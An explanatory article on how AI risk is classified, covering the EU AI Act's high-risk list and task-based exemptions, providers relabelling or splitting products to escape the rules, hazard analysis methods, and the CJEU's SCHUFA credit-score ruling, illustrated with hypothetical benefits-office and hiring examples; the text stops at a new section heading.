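# Classifying AI risk by whole use, by task or by single step

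## What can be rated: uses, functions, tasks and steps

Risk classification sorts AI systems, or their parts, into levels of risk that determine which rules or safeguards apply. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, sets heavy requirements for systems it labels high-risk, and imposes light duties or none on most others. Regulators elsewhere, standards bodies, hospitals and software companies have their own schemes, which sort very different things.

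Classifying AI by risk lets regulators avoid putting a spam filter through the checks that suit a system used to refuse benefits. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a regulator that does not mean to intervene everywhere needs some way of deciding where. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe the high-risk label as a set of requirements meant to ensure that a system performs accurately and that somebody has assessed and reduced its risks. The label does not ban a system, but meeting the requirements costs money, which gives companies a reason to prefer a lower label.

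Anyone assigning a risk level first has to choose the unit of classification, the thing being rated. It may be a use case (a purpose in a setting, such as selecting job applicants) or a function (one distinct capability of a product that may have several). Smaller units are a task (a piece of work within a use case) and a step (a single operation or action within a task).

The choice of what to rate can change the result even when everybody agrees on the facts. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Gasiola and colleagues show that the probability depends on which event an assessor counts. The chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually low. The chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year is much higher, because it accumulates across people and over time. In a hypothetical example, a program misreads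 one income figure in 2,000, and a benefits office uses it to process 20,000 claims a year, with one figure in each. The chance of a misreading is 0.05 per cent for a single claim. Over the year, the office should expect ten misreadings, and if the errors are independent, the chance of having none is (1 − 1/2,000)^20,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000.

Severity also depends on the unit being rated. A wrong digit in a database harms nobody by itself, but if it leads to a refused claim, it can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

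### One benefits office at four levels

An imaginary office pays a monthly benefit to people whose income is below a limit, say €1,200. A claimant sends in a form and a payslip. Software reads both, checks that the form is complete, pulls out the income figure and compares it with the limit. It then recommends that a case handler grant or refuse the claim, and the handler signs the decision.

The use is deciding eligibility, and the AI Act starts at this level. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, a website's copy of the legal text, lists evaluating people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits as a high-risk use. The lawmakers' reasoning, in the same site's *Recital 58*, is more about the claimants than the technology. Claimants typically depend on the benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority. The European Commission's *Essential Services*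 guidance gives the example of a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, and counts it as high-risk even though the handler signs off on the decision.

Reading documents is a function. An archive could use the same function to index old letters, where a misread digit would do little harm, so rating a function still requires considering its setting. A single product, such as a chatbot, can also combine functions that deserve different ratings. The European Commission would exempt a chatbot that gives the handler facts, such as the claimant's age, as long as the handler reviews the information. It treats a chatbot that answers legal questions about that claimant's case as high-risk, because the answers have a material influence on the decision, meaning that they affect its substance and therefore its outcome.

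Checking that an application form is complete is a task. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission accepts that software which flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant could avoid being classed as high-risk because it performs a "narrow procedural task". A flag for possible irregularities or fraud might look much the same on the handler's screen, but the Commission's examples class the software that produces it as high-risk because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

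Extracting the income figure is a step. Suppose the claimant's payslip shows €1,140, but the program swaps two digits and records €1,410. The form is complete, the comparison is correct (1,410 is more than 1,200), and the handler sees a tidy summary that recommends refusal as a result. The claimant loses a benefit she was entitled to because of an error in a step that few people would call a decision.

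Copying a number from a payslip into a field sounds safe when described on its own. It fits one of the AI Act's own examples of a narrow procedural task, turning unstructured data into structured data. But the risk to the claimant depends on whether anybody looks at the payslip again. The Commission's exemptions for the fact-giving chatbot and for tools that summarise medical reports both require a handler to review the information before deciding. Handlers who do so will catch the €1,410, but it seems optimistic to count on that if they have a few minutes per claim and the summary is nearly always right.

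The reading program would probably carry the high-risk label in this office, because under the draft guidelines components count as one system when their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The same program would have a stronger case for exemption if it were sold separately to an office where handlers compare the figures with the limit themselves, although a handler there who trusted its figure of €1,410 would still refuse the claim.

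An analyst who looked only at single steps would miss other failures. Suppose the form checker returns a form because a self-employed claimant left the employer's number blank. The letter goes to the right address and allows fourteen days for a reply, but the claimant is in hospital, and on the fifteenth day another program closes the claim. The checker, the mailing system and the closing program all worked as specified, so testing them one by one would find no malfunction, even though the claimant would go without money they needed.

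### Classification and hazard analysis

Under the draft guidelines, the provider (the party that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name) must assess the intended use before the system goes on the market or into service. The resulting label determines which duties apply.

Hazard analysis is a search for ways a system can cause harm. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of an AI system that allocates public services. Bias from the training data is the hazard, and discriminatory allocation is the accident that can follow. In the benefits office, a wrong income figure in a claim file is a hazard if nobody is due to check it, and the lost benefit is the harm. A label alone does not suggest a remedy, but an analyst who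 finds the hazard can propose one, such as showing handlers an image of the payslip beside any figure within €300 of the limit.

The AI Act uses the first activity to decide who must carry out the second. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the rule as it stood in July 2026, a high-risk system needs a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life and that identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not require this for other systems. The rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

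Because classification comes first, a provider that concludes its reading program performs only a narrow procedural task is not obliged by Article 9 to look for misread figures, even though that search might have shown the conclusion to be wrong. The European Commission states in its draft that, beyond the listed conditions for exemption, there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether the system poses a significant risk. This order is defensible because classification is meant to save the effort of a full hazard analysis for every system. That requires a simpler test at the start, which will sometimes give the wrong answer.

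Safety engineers have two well-established methods for the search. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the specific ways each part of a system, or each step of a process, can go wrong, and ranks these failure modes so that engineers know where to begin. The US military developed it in the 1940s and documented it in 1949, according to *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE. An FMEA of the benefits office would list "income figure misread" as a failure mode.

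Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and described it in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. *An STPA Primer* traces the method to systems theory, whereas older methods are based on reliability theory. Analysts use STPA to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback among people, organisations and machines, including cases in which no part has failed. An example of an unsafe command is an instruction to close a claim while the claimant is in hospital and cannot answer.

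Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) treat the two methods as complementary in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. With either method, the analyst must still choose a unit to analyse. In their account of FMEA, an engineer may analyse a bicycle, its tyre or the process of assembling it, and each choice would presumably produce a rather different list of failure modes.

### Gaming by reclassification

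Providers and deployers (the parties that use a system) have an incentive to seek lower risk levels, and the AI Act leaves much of the assessment to them. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation of risk suits it. For example, a company could treat an unobserved harm as having zero probability, and then collect very little data.

Gaming by reclassification means, more narrowly, changing how a system is described or divided so that lighter rules apply while the risk stays the same. The description matters because the AI Act's rules depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The vendor of the benefits software could replace "eligibility assessment" in the brochure with "document support". Or it could sell the reader, the form checker and the comparison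 with the limit as three modest tools. The claimant with the €1,140 payslip would get the same refusal in either case.

The European Commission has anticipated both moves. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which set out the general principles, do not let a provider avoid the high-risk label just by stating that it excludes high-risk uses if its examples and product positioning promote them. The draft chapter on the listed uses requires split architectures to be assessed as a whole. It is harder to know how often an authority would notice these moves when the brochure is carefully worded or the system is neatly divided into three products.

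A lower rating can also be deserved. If the vendor removes the recommendation and shows the handler the payslip, and the office gives handlers time to read it, the risk to the claimant falls and lighter rules make sense. But outsiders may find it hard to tell a real redesign from a cosmetic one, because both can produce very similar paperwork.

### Five questions for every case

Five questions make it possible to compare schemes that look as different as a European statute and a hospital's failure worksheet. The first is what the scheme rates. The unit a scheme officially rates can differ from the one it uses in practice. For example, the AI Act lists uses, but its exemptions depend on tasks.

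Under the AI Act, the provider does the rating, and market surveillance authorities supervise. The rater may not have the most important facts. In the benefits example, the vendor may know the reader's error rate, but only the office knows how long a handler spends on each claim.

The next question is which failures the scheme caught and which it missed. Real failures count for more than predicted ones, though a rule that has not yet taken effect has no record to examine. A failure can be a fault inside a step, such as the misread payslip, or a harm that arises between steps, such as the claim that closed while its owner was in hospital.

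A fourth question is which changes in description would lower the rating, and whether they would also lower the risk. The scheme is easy to game if adding a sentence to a manual lowers the rating but not the risk.

Finally, rating each step can take more work than rating a whole use, because a list of steps may run to dozens of entries that somebody has to revise whenever the process changes. Gasiola and colleagues note that estimating a probability of harm may mean going through billions of pieces of data, such as user logs, which small and medium-sized companies would find especially hard to afford. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in the machine-learning industry and concluded that FMEA and STPA could give useful structure to assessing social and ethical risks, but that the industry's fast pace made both methods hard to adopt.

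## The EU AI Act: a list of uses with exemptions for tasks

Under the EU AI Act, a provider first checks whether its system serves one of the uses that lawmakers listed as high-risk. If it does, the provider may then check whether the system's task within that use is so limited that the high-risk rules need not apply. The Commission calls this exemption the "filter".

### Two routes into the high-risk class

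The route in Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 6* page, which gives the wording before a 2026 amendment, lists two conditions that must both hold. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Those laws must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before it goes on sale.

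The route in Article 6(2) covers systems that serve a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring software and the imaginary office's benefits software. Only systems on this route can use the filter.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and narrowed the product route. AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as user assistance, convenience, service efficiency or quality control, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a lift manufacturer adds a program that predicts where passengers are waiting and sends cars there. The manufacturer can call this service efficiency, but if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open, the program is still a safety component. An engineer can determine this by examining the lift. The rules for listed uses have no equivalent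 test based on the consequences of failure.

### A closed list

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the specific uses listed count as high-risk. Under employment, for example, point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, which includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

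The European Commission describes the list as exhaustive in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

The limits of the list can look odd to the people affected. Under the draft guidelines, software that follows a suspect through camera footage by matching face and gait against a database performs remote biometric identification, which is a listed use, but software that follows someone by a red scarf, a number plate or the places where they validated a train ticket does not, because it uses no biometric data. Similarly, the Commission does not treat a money-laundering detector as a law-enforcement system when an accounting firm runs it to meet its own legal duties, because the firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police. A false alarm could presumably cause an innocent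 client much the same trouble whether the firm was acting for itself or for the police.

A list of this kind has a practical advantage. A provider can usually settle such cases by reading, without estimating the probability of anything.

Adding a human to the process does not take a system off the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that high-risk systems need human oversight anyway. Involvement matters only in deciding whether a system qualifies for an exemption. It can help to show that the software's task is minor, but a provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to take part.

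### What the provider intends

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose, so a provider that describes a narrow use can keep other uses out of the classification. The European Commission limits this for software with many uses. For example, a company might sell a chatbot "for any office task" and never mention hiring. Unless its manuals, contracts and advertising consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable.

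If a chatbot's provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials and an employer still uses the chatbot to rank applicants, the employer has changed the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act.

The 2026 amendment gives the original provider a further reason to write such an exclusion. Normally it must help the new provider by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and allowing access for testing. According to the European Parliament and Council, this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer in the example would then have to search for failures in a chatbot whose maker owed it no information about them. Applicants bear the consequences when employers put software to uses its maker has ruled out, although it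 is fair to say that employers should not do so.

### Four kinds of exempt task

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system intended for any of four kinds of task: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a finished human activity, detecting patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, or preparing for an assessment. The European Commission wants providers to interpret all four narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

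A narrow procedural task changes the form or arrangement of information without judging it. For example, software may sort school applications by the grade applied for, using what applicants wrote on the form. In the Commission's example from border control, a program may scan visa files, convert them to text for indexing, put each item into a fixed folder such as "travel itinerary" or "supporting evidence", and mark exact duplicates. The program loses the exemption if it ranks documents in a way that evaluates them, hides any of them, suggests next steps, or labels material "useful" or "less useful".

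The distinction between sorting documents and rating their usefulness has a sensible basis. A visa officer who opens the "supporting evidence" folder still has to decide what a bank statement proves. If the program labels the statement "less useful", it has made part of that decision for her, and she may skip the document. But sorting can also mislead. If the program files an employer's letter under "translations", an officer in a hurry may conclude that the applicant sent no proof of a job. The program could still qualify for the exemption, because the condition concerns what a system is intended to do, and nobody intended the misfiling.

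The exemption for improving finished work is meant for tasks such as polishing a text that a person has already drafted. The Commission points out that lawmakers chose the word "improve" over "review". The human activity must be complete and have produced a result, which the software may refine but not replace with a materially different one. Tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work for quality assurance can qualify, but a tool that checks a decision and proposes a substantially different one cannot.

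The Commission adds that an improvement should not change the rights, or the legal or economic position, of the people affected. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with flagging errors. In the benefits office, a tool that flagged that the payslip's €1,140 had become €1,410 would be useful because the handler would then reverse the refusal, which would change the claimant's position. The Commission's wording extends to people affected by decisions that others make on the basis of the output, so it would cover this claimant even though the handler, not the tool, reversed the refusal.

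The Act is somewhat less strict about software that looks for patterns in past decisions. Its example is a program that finds anomalies in how a teacher grades. The Commission adds an example from public administration: software that analyses completed eligibility checks for quality assurance, without proposing outcomes on live cases or appraising staff. A person must finish the assessment before the software makes the comparison. The software must not infer criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. If it finds a discrepancy, it should explain what differs, so that a person can properly review the case before changing anything. Such a tool measures consistency, so it might find nothing unusual at an office that had wrongly refused the same kind of claimant for years.

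A preparatory task, such as indexing, searching or linking documents, comes before the assessment starts. The Commission would also count a system that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance as preparatory, because it gives general information and does not evaluate the case. A system that makes a specific recommendation would not qualify. The classification depends on the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. Closeness is only a rough guide to influence, though. The EU's Court of Justice had already dealt in 2023 with a credit score that could settle a loan application before the bank looked at it.

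### Profiling cancels the exemption

A system that serves a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even when its task would otherwise be exempt. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. In the European Commission's view, a customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route, description and container number is not profiling people, because it evaluates goods.

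In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses software to find deviations from its earlier recruitment decisions before a hiring round ends. The software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The exemption for detecting patterns might otherwise have applied, but the Commission classes the system as high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. Profiling can therefore make a system high-risk even when the people profiled are not the job applicants.

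This rule does much to limit the exemption. A vendor might argue that scoring job applicants is "preparatory", but the exemption does not apply if the score evaluates how well a person is likely to perform at work.

### The type of task stands in for the risk

Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The article then provides that this rule applies where any of the four conditions holds. A lawyer could read these sentences as separate requirements, so that a provider would have to show both that the task is limited and that the risk is low.

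Under paragraph 88 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system needs to meet only one of the four conditions for exemption. It may then count as posing no significant risk, "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", and the provider need not assess the risk separately. There are no other conditions, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label by proving that some other kind of task is harmless.

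The Act therefore uses the type of task as a proxy for risk, which can make the risk seem higher or lower than it is. Suppose an employer uses software to score applications for a weekend job but interviews every applicant anyway. The score changes almost nothing, yet the software counts as high-risk because scoring people is not an exempt task and is likely to be profiling. Or suppose two programs copy income figures from payslips into a form for an official to consider, and one misreads 1 figure in 2,000 while the other misreads 1 in 20. The four conditions don't distinguish between them, because both programs have the same intended task and no condition refers to accuracy.

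The Commission does bring back part of the risk question, because it wants providers to interpret the conditions in light of the opening test, so that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome. A provider cannot simply write "procedural" in its file. It is less clear whether the provider must consider the influence of the system's errors as well as its influence when it works correctly. A program that adds nothing of its own to a decision when it copies a figure correctly may settle that decision when it copies the figure wrongly. If errors count as influence, few programs that copy important facts could be exempt, and the Act's own example of turning unstructured data into structured data would be hard to explain. If they do not count, the exemption covers the payslip reader that gets one figure in 20 wrong.

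Paragraph 88 spares providers a full analysis at the start and also makes their claims easier to verify. An authority can check what task a system performs from documents and a demonstration, but checking a claim of low risk may require data that only the provider holds. Still, the lift example shows that lawmakers could add a question about malfunction without requiring a full analysis.

### A recruitment tool in five modules

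Suppose a vendor sells hiring software to a supermarket chain, which receives 4,000 applications for 50 jobs. The first module parses each CV into a record with fields for jobs, dates and qualifications. The second removes duplicate applications, the third gives every applicant a score from 0 to 100, the fourth ranks them, and the last emails invitations to the top 200. Rating each module separately under the Act and the draft guidelines changes the result, as the table shows.

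| Module | Rated alone | Rated as part of this product |
|---|---|---|
| Parses CVs | Probably exempt, because it turns unstructured data into structured data | High-risk, because the scores depend on its records |
| Removes duplicates | Probably exempt if it only marks exact copies; doubtful if it deletes applications | High-risk, because it determines which applications receive a score |
| Scores applicants | High-risk, because it evaluates and profiles candidates | High-risk |
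| Ranks applicants | High-risk, because it orders candidates by merit | High-risk |
| Sends invitations | Probably exempt, and perhaps too simple to count as AI | High-risk if it is AI, because it carries out the selection |

A vendor who rated each of the five modules separately could hope to exempt three of them. The European Commission prevents this in paragraph 75 of the draft, which also treats the benefits office's programs as one system. Paragraph 90 applies the same principle to the filter, so a component that would qualify for the exemption on its own loses it inside such a system. The rule also covers software agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. For example, an agent that reads the inbox, another that compares CVs with the job advertisement and a third that books interviews would together count as a single hiring system.

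The CV parser shows why this rule is useful. Suppose that 600 of the 4,000 applicants use a two-column layout, and that the parser drops the oldest job from one in ten of those CVs. Sixty people are then scored on incomplete work histories, and some of them miss an interview even though the scoring module works as designed. Since the whole product is high-risk, the vendor's risk management has to include the parser, where the fault lies. If the parser had its own exemption, the vendor might test only the scoring, and a test that started from the parsed records would miss the fault.

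A smaller concern is that the duplicate remover deletes files, whereas the Commission's exempt visa program only marks exact duplicates and hides nothing. If a father and son with the same name and address both apply, and the module mistakes the second application for a repeat of the first, one of them is eliminated without being scored. If the module only marked the two files, a recruiter could notice the mistake.

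Paragraph 76 still allows the exemption for parts that are genuinely separable. These parts must be strictly procedural or preparatory and must not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The law firm Freshfields calls this a limited carve-out in its summary of the draft. In the product above, the parser fails the test because it feeds the scores. The invitation module could pass if the vendor removed the automatic cut-off and a recruiter chose whom to invite, because the module would then only send letters about her decision.

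A vendor would also have a good case for exempting the parser if it sold the parser on its own to an employer whose recruiters read every original CV and used the records only to find telephone numbers. But the vendor may not know what its customers do with the records. If the supermarket chain buys the parser from one company and a scoring program from another, and connects them, the result is a hiring system with the same fault, even though each vendor may have described its own product honestly.

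The draft guidelines only partly settle who is responsible for the combination. The scoring program is high-risk by itself, so its vendor already has a provider's duties. The amended Article 25 adopted by the European Parliament and Council requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. This requirement suits cases where the vendor chose the parser. If the supermarket chain joined the two products itself, it may have become a provider by changing the parser's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on such chains of responsibility.

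Relabelling the modules would not help the vendor much. A "match indicator" in three colours still ranks people, and the Commission counts sorting material into "useful" and "less useful" as a value judgement even when the software produces no number. Sorting applications by the post applied for resembles the Commission's school example and would probably be exempt.

A check for a forklift licence is harder to classify. A program that displayed beside each name whether the applicant has a licence would do little more than copy a fact. If the same program removed everyone without a licence, it would be filtering applications, which Annex III names as part of the high-risk use. It would also remove people whose licence the parser had failed to find. The two versions might differ by a single setting, so a provider that wanted the exemption would need to lock that setting rather than let the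 customer change it.

### Checks on the provider's own assessment

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. An employer that buys an exempt tool therefore has little reason to question the provider's decision, although the European Commission encourages buyers to check the exemption in the EU's database of AI systems.

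The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. Under the draft guidelines, the documentation should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. It need not include error rates, test results or an estimate of harm, because the Commission considers a separate risk assessment unnecessary. An authority can request the documentation at any time.

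Providers must also register exempted systems in the EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept this duty in the 2026 amendment, describing registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but reduced the information required. The amended list on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page still includes the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the exemption condition the provider relies on, and whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

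The amended rules no longer require an exempted system's entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. Both appear in the earlier wording, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces. Without them, a rejected applicant who looked up a CV parser could learn that the vendor considers its function a narrow procedural task, but not why. An official in Lisbon could not tell from the entry whether the product was available in Portugal.

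Lawmakers justified the cut as a way to reduce costs. The provider must still keep the full reasoning on file, so an authority can get it by asking, with only a delay. The cut affects the public more, because people have no right to the file under this procedure. Listed systems in biometrics, law enforcement and migration are registered in a non-public section of the database, so a visa applicant could not look up the program that sorts visa files.

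According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate the classification against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the provider was wrong, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action, and it can set a deadline. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states if people use the system outside the authority's own territory.

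Under Article 80, a provider faces fines if it does not bring the system into compliance in time, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements for high-risk systems. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it by the deadline faces no fine under the article. This is reasonable towards small companies that have misread a difficult text. It also means that a company can classify a doubtful system as not high-risk, keep a plausible memo in its files and change course if anyone objects. To fine it for circumvention, the authority would have to prove that the company intended to avoid the requirements.

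Authorities also have to find the doubtful cases first. They may search the database, but they are unlikely to learn from a brief entry for a CV parser that its records are used to calculate a score. They would learn more from a rejected applicant's complaint, if the applicant knew that software had read the CV. In New York City, employers decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers them.

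Under the amendment, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, has sole supervision of most systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. If a developer of large language models sold its own recruitment assistant, the AI Office would supervise the developer as a provider, with powers to demand access, inspect premises and impose fines. A small vendor that built a similar assistant on the same model would answer to a national authority. Consistent decisions will therefore depend partly on how closely the authorities follow the same guidelines.

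Those guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter in practice because Article 80 directs authorities to use them. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, more than three months late. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, the draft is open for comment until 23 July 2026, before formal adoption. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The reasoning about split systems and paragraph 88 could change before then.

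### Later dates and a grace period

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council moved the date for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The classification rules also start on these dates, so there is no enforcement record yet to show how well the filter separates harmless systems from harmful ones.

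The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Lawmakers explain that a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model had lawfully gone on the market or into service by then. If a vendor sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling unchanged copies without meeting the new requirements. This exemption has no general end date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The benefits office would therefore eventually come under the rules, while a private employer with the same kind of software might not.

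The grace period gives a vendor a way to avoid the rules without redescribing or splitting anything. It may also discourage improvements. A vendor that discovered the parser's problem with two-column CVs might hesitate to redesign the module if the change were large enough to bring the whole product under the Act. Software companies revise their products often, which should limit how long the grace period lasts in practice, but the amendment leaves room to argue about which changes are significant.

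### The dispute over fixed categories

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, every system that served a listed use was automatically high-risk. Lawmakers added exemptions during the negotiations. In September 2023, more than a hundred civil society organisations called on them to remove what the organisations saw as a loophole that would let companies decide for themselves whether the rules applied. The European Parliament's lawyers also criticised the proposed conditions for exemption that autumn, warning that they would create legal uncertainty and conflict with the Act's aim of protecting people from high-risk systems.

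The law as adopted partly answers these objections. The profiling rule excludes many of the systems that most worried critics from the exemption, and authorities can use the documentation, registration and Article 80 to challenge a provider. But the company that benefits from the exemption is still the first to judge whether it applies, which was the critics' central complaint. The 2026 amendment also removed the summary of reasons that would have let civil society groups check that judgement.

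Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) object to the whole method of fixed categories. They argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that the Act sorts systems by broad fields of application and lacks a method for assessing risk in concrete situations. They propose building realistic scenarios, using a framework borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An assessor would consider the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and what responses are available, then weigh the competing values in a proportionality test.

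Their method would distinguish cases that the Act's list treats alike. The CV parser with the two-column fault would score badly at the supermarket chain, where nobody reopens the original CV, and much better at a small firm where the owner reads each one. The method would also separate the accurate payslip reader from the inaccurate one. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) reaches a related conclusion from a legal perspective. He supports risk-based regulation but argues that important provisions of the Act are not based on risk, and that the Commission and the authorities can correct much of this in how they apply it.

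Supporters of a fixed list value its certainty and low cost. The European Commission says the closed list keeps the rules targeted and spares most systems in the eight areas unnecessary burdens. A classification has the same effect in every member state. A vendor can find out in an afternoon whether hiring software is on the list, and so can its competitors and customers. If systems were classified by scenario, the vendor would need to know how each customer works, and two competent assessors could reach different results for the same product.

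Scenarios would also give providers new ways to game the classification. Gasiola and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper, criticise the vagueness of the Act's concept of risk and warn of "risk hacking", a warning that applies especially when the provider chooses the scenarios. A vendor could describe a careful recruiter who opens every CV, just as it can now describe a scoring module as document support. Replacing the list altogether would make the test less crude, but outsiders would mostly lose the ability to check it.

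The case for using scenarios is stronger at the filter than at the list, because by that stage the provider already knows that its system serves a sensitive use, and there are fewer systems to consider. A provider seeking to exempt a CV parser could describe one plausible error, trace its effect on the applicant, and name the person who would notice it. This would take far less work than full risk management, and it would record the fact that the parser's risk mainly depends on. It would not stop a dishonest provider, but an authority could visit a customer and check whether the named person ever opened the original CV.

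According to the European Commission's text of Article 6, the Commission may add or modify exemption conditions where there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition where equally good evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. There will probably be more evidence for widening the exemptions than for narrowing them, because providers have a commercial reason to document harmless systems that the rules cover, while providers of exempt systems have no duty under Chapter III to look for harm that would justify deleting a condition.

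## Credit scores: when a preparatory step counts as the decision

Software that only prepares a decision can still settle it if the person meant to decide nearly always follows the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such a case in December 2023, before the AI Act became law. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to pay and sells those estimates to banks, shops and phone companies.

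A SCHUFA score is a probability. The company places a person in a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group did. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts.

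Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

### Article 22 and its three elements

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody invokes it.

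A company may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Anyone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 therefore applies to a decision, not to a product or a use. OQ's case depended on whether that decision was the lender's refusal or the score that SCHUFA had sent beforehand. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

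The Court held that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met. The first is that there must be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. The Court read the term broadly, partly because the law's introductory text says a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that the result of a creditworthiness calculation could qualify.

The decision must also be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Court considered this requirement met. It assessed how SCHUFA produced the score, so the score still counts as automated even if a bank clerk reads it before refusing a loan.

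The lender's behaviour matters for the remaining element, the effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in "almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. On that basis the CJEU held that the score affected the applicant at least significantly. Calculating a score is therefore itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

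### The gap between two firms

The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA could then call its score a preparatory act, and OQ would have no right to learn the score's logic from SCHUFA, which would have made no automated decision. Even if the refusal fell under Article 22 and the lender owed her an explanation, it generally could not explain the score, because it does not have the information.

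Hubrig (2026), commenting on the German cases that followed in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it supplied only a non-binding probability.

The European Commission's draft rule on split systems under the AI Act closes a similar gap. But classification under the Act depends on a system's intended purpose, while under Article 22, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what its recipient does with it. SCHUFA could therefore send the same score to two lenders and make a decision in one case but not the other.

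This makes it harder for a credit agency to escape the test by rewording a brochure. It also means the agency needs to know how its customers work, and an applicant may have to prove what happened inside a bank.

### Two lenders with the same score

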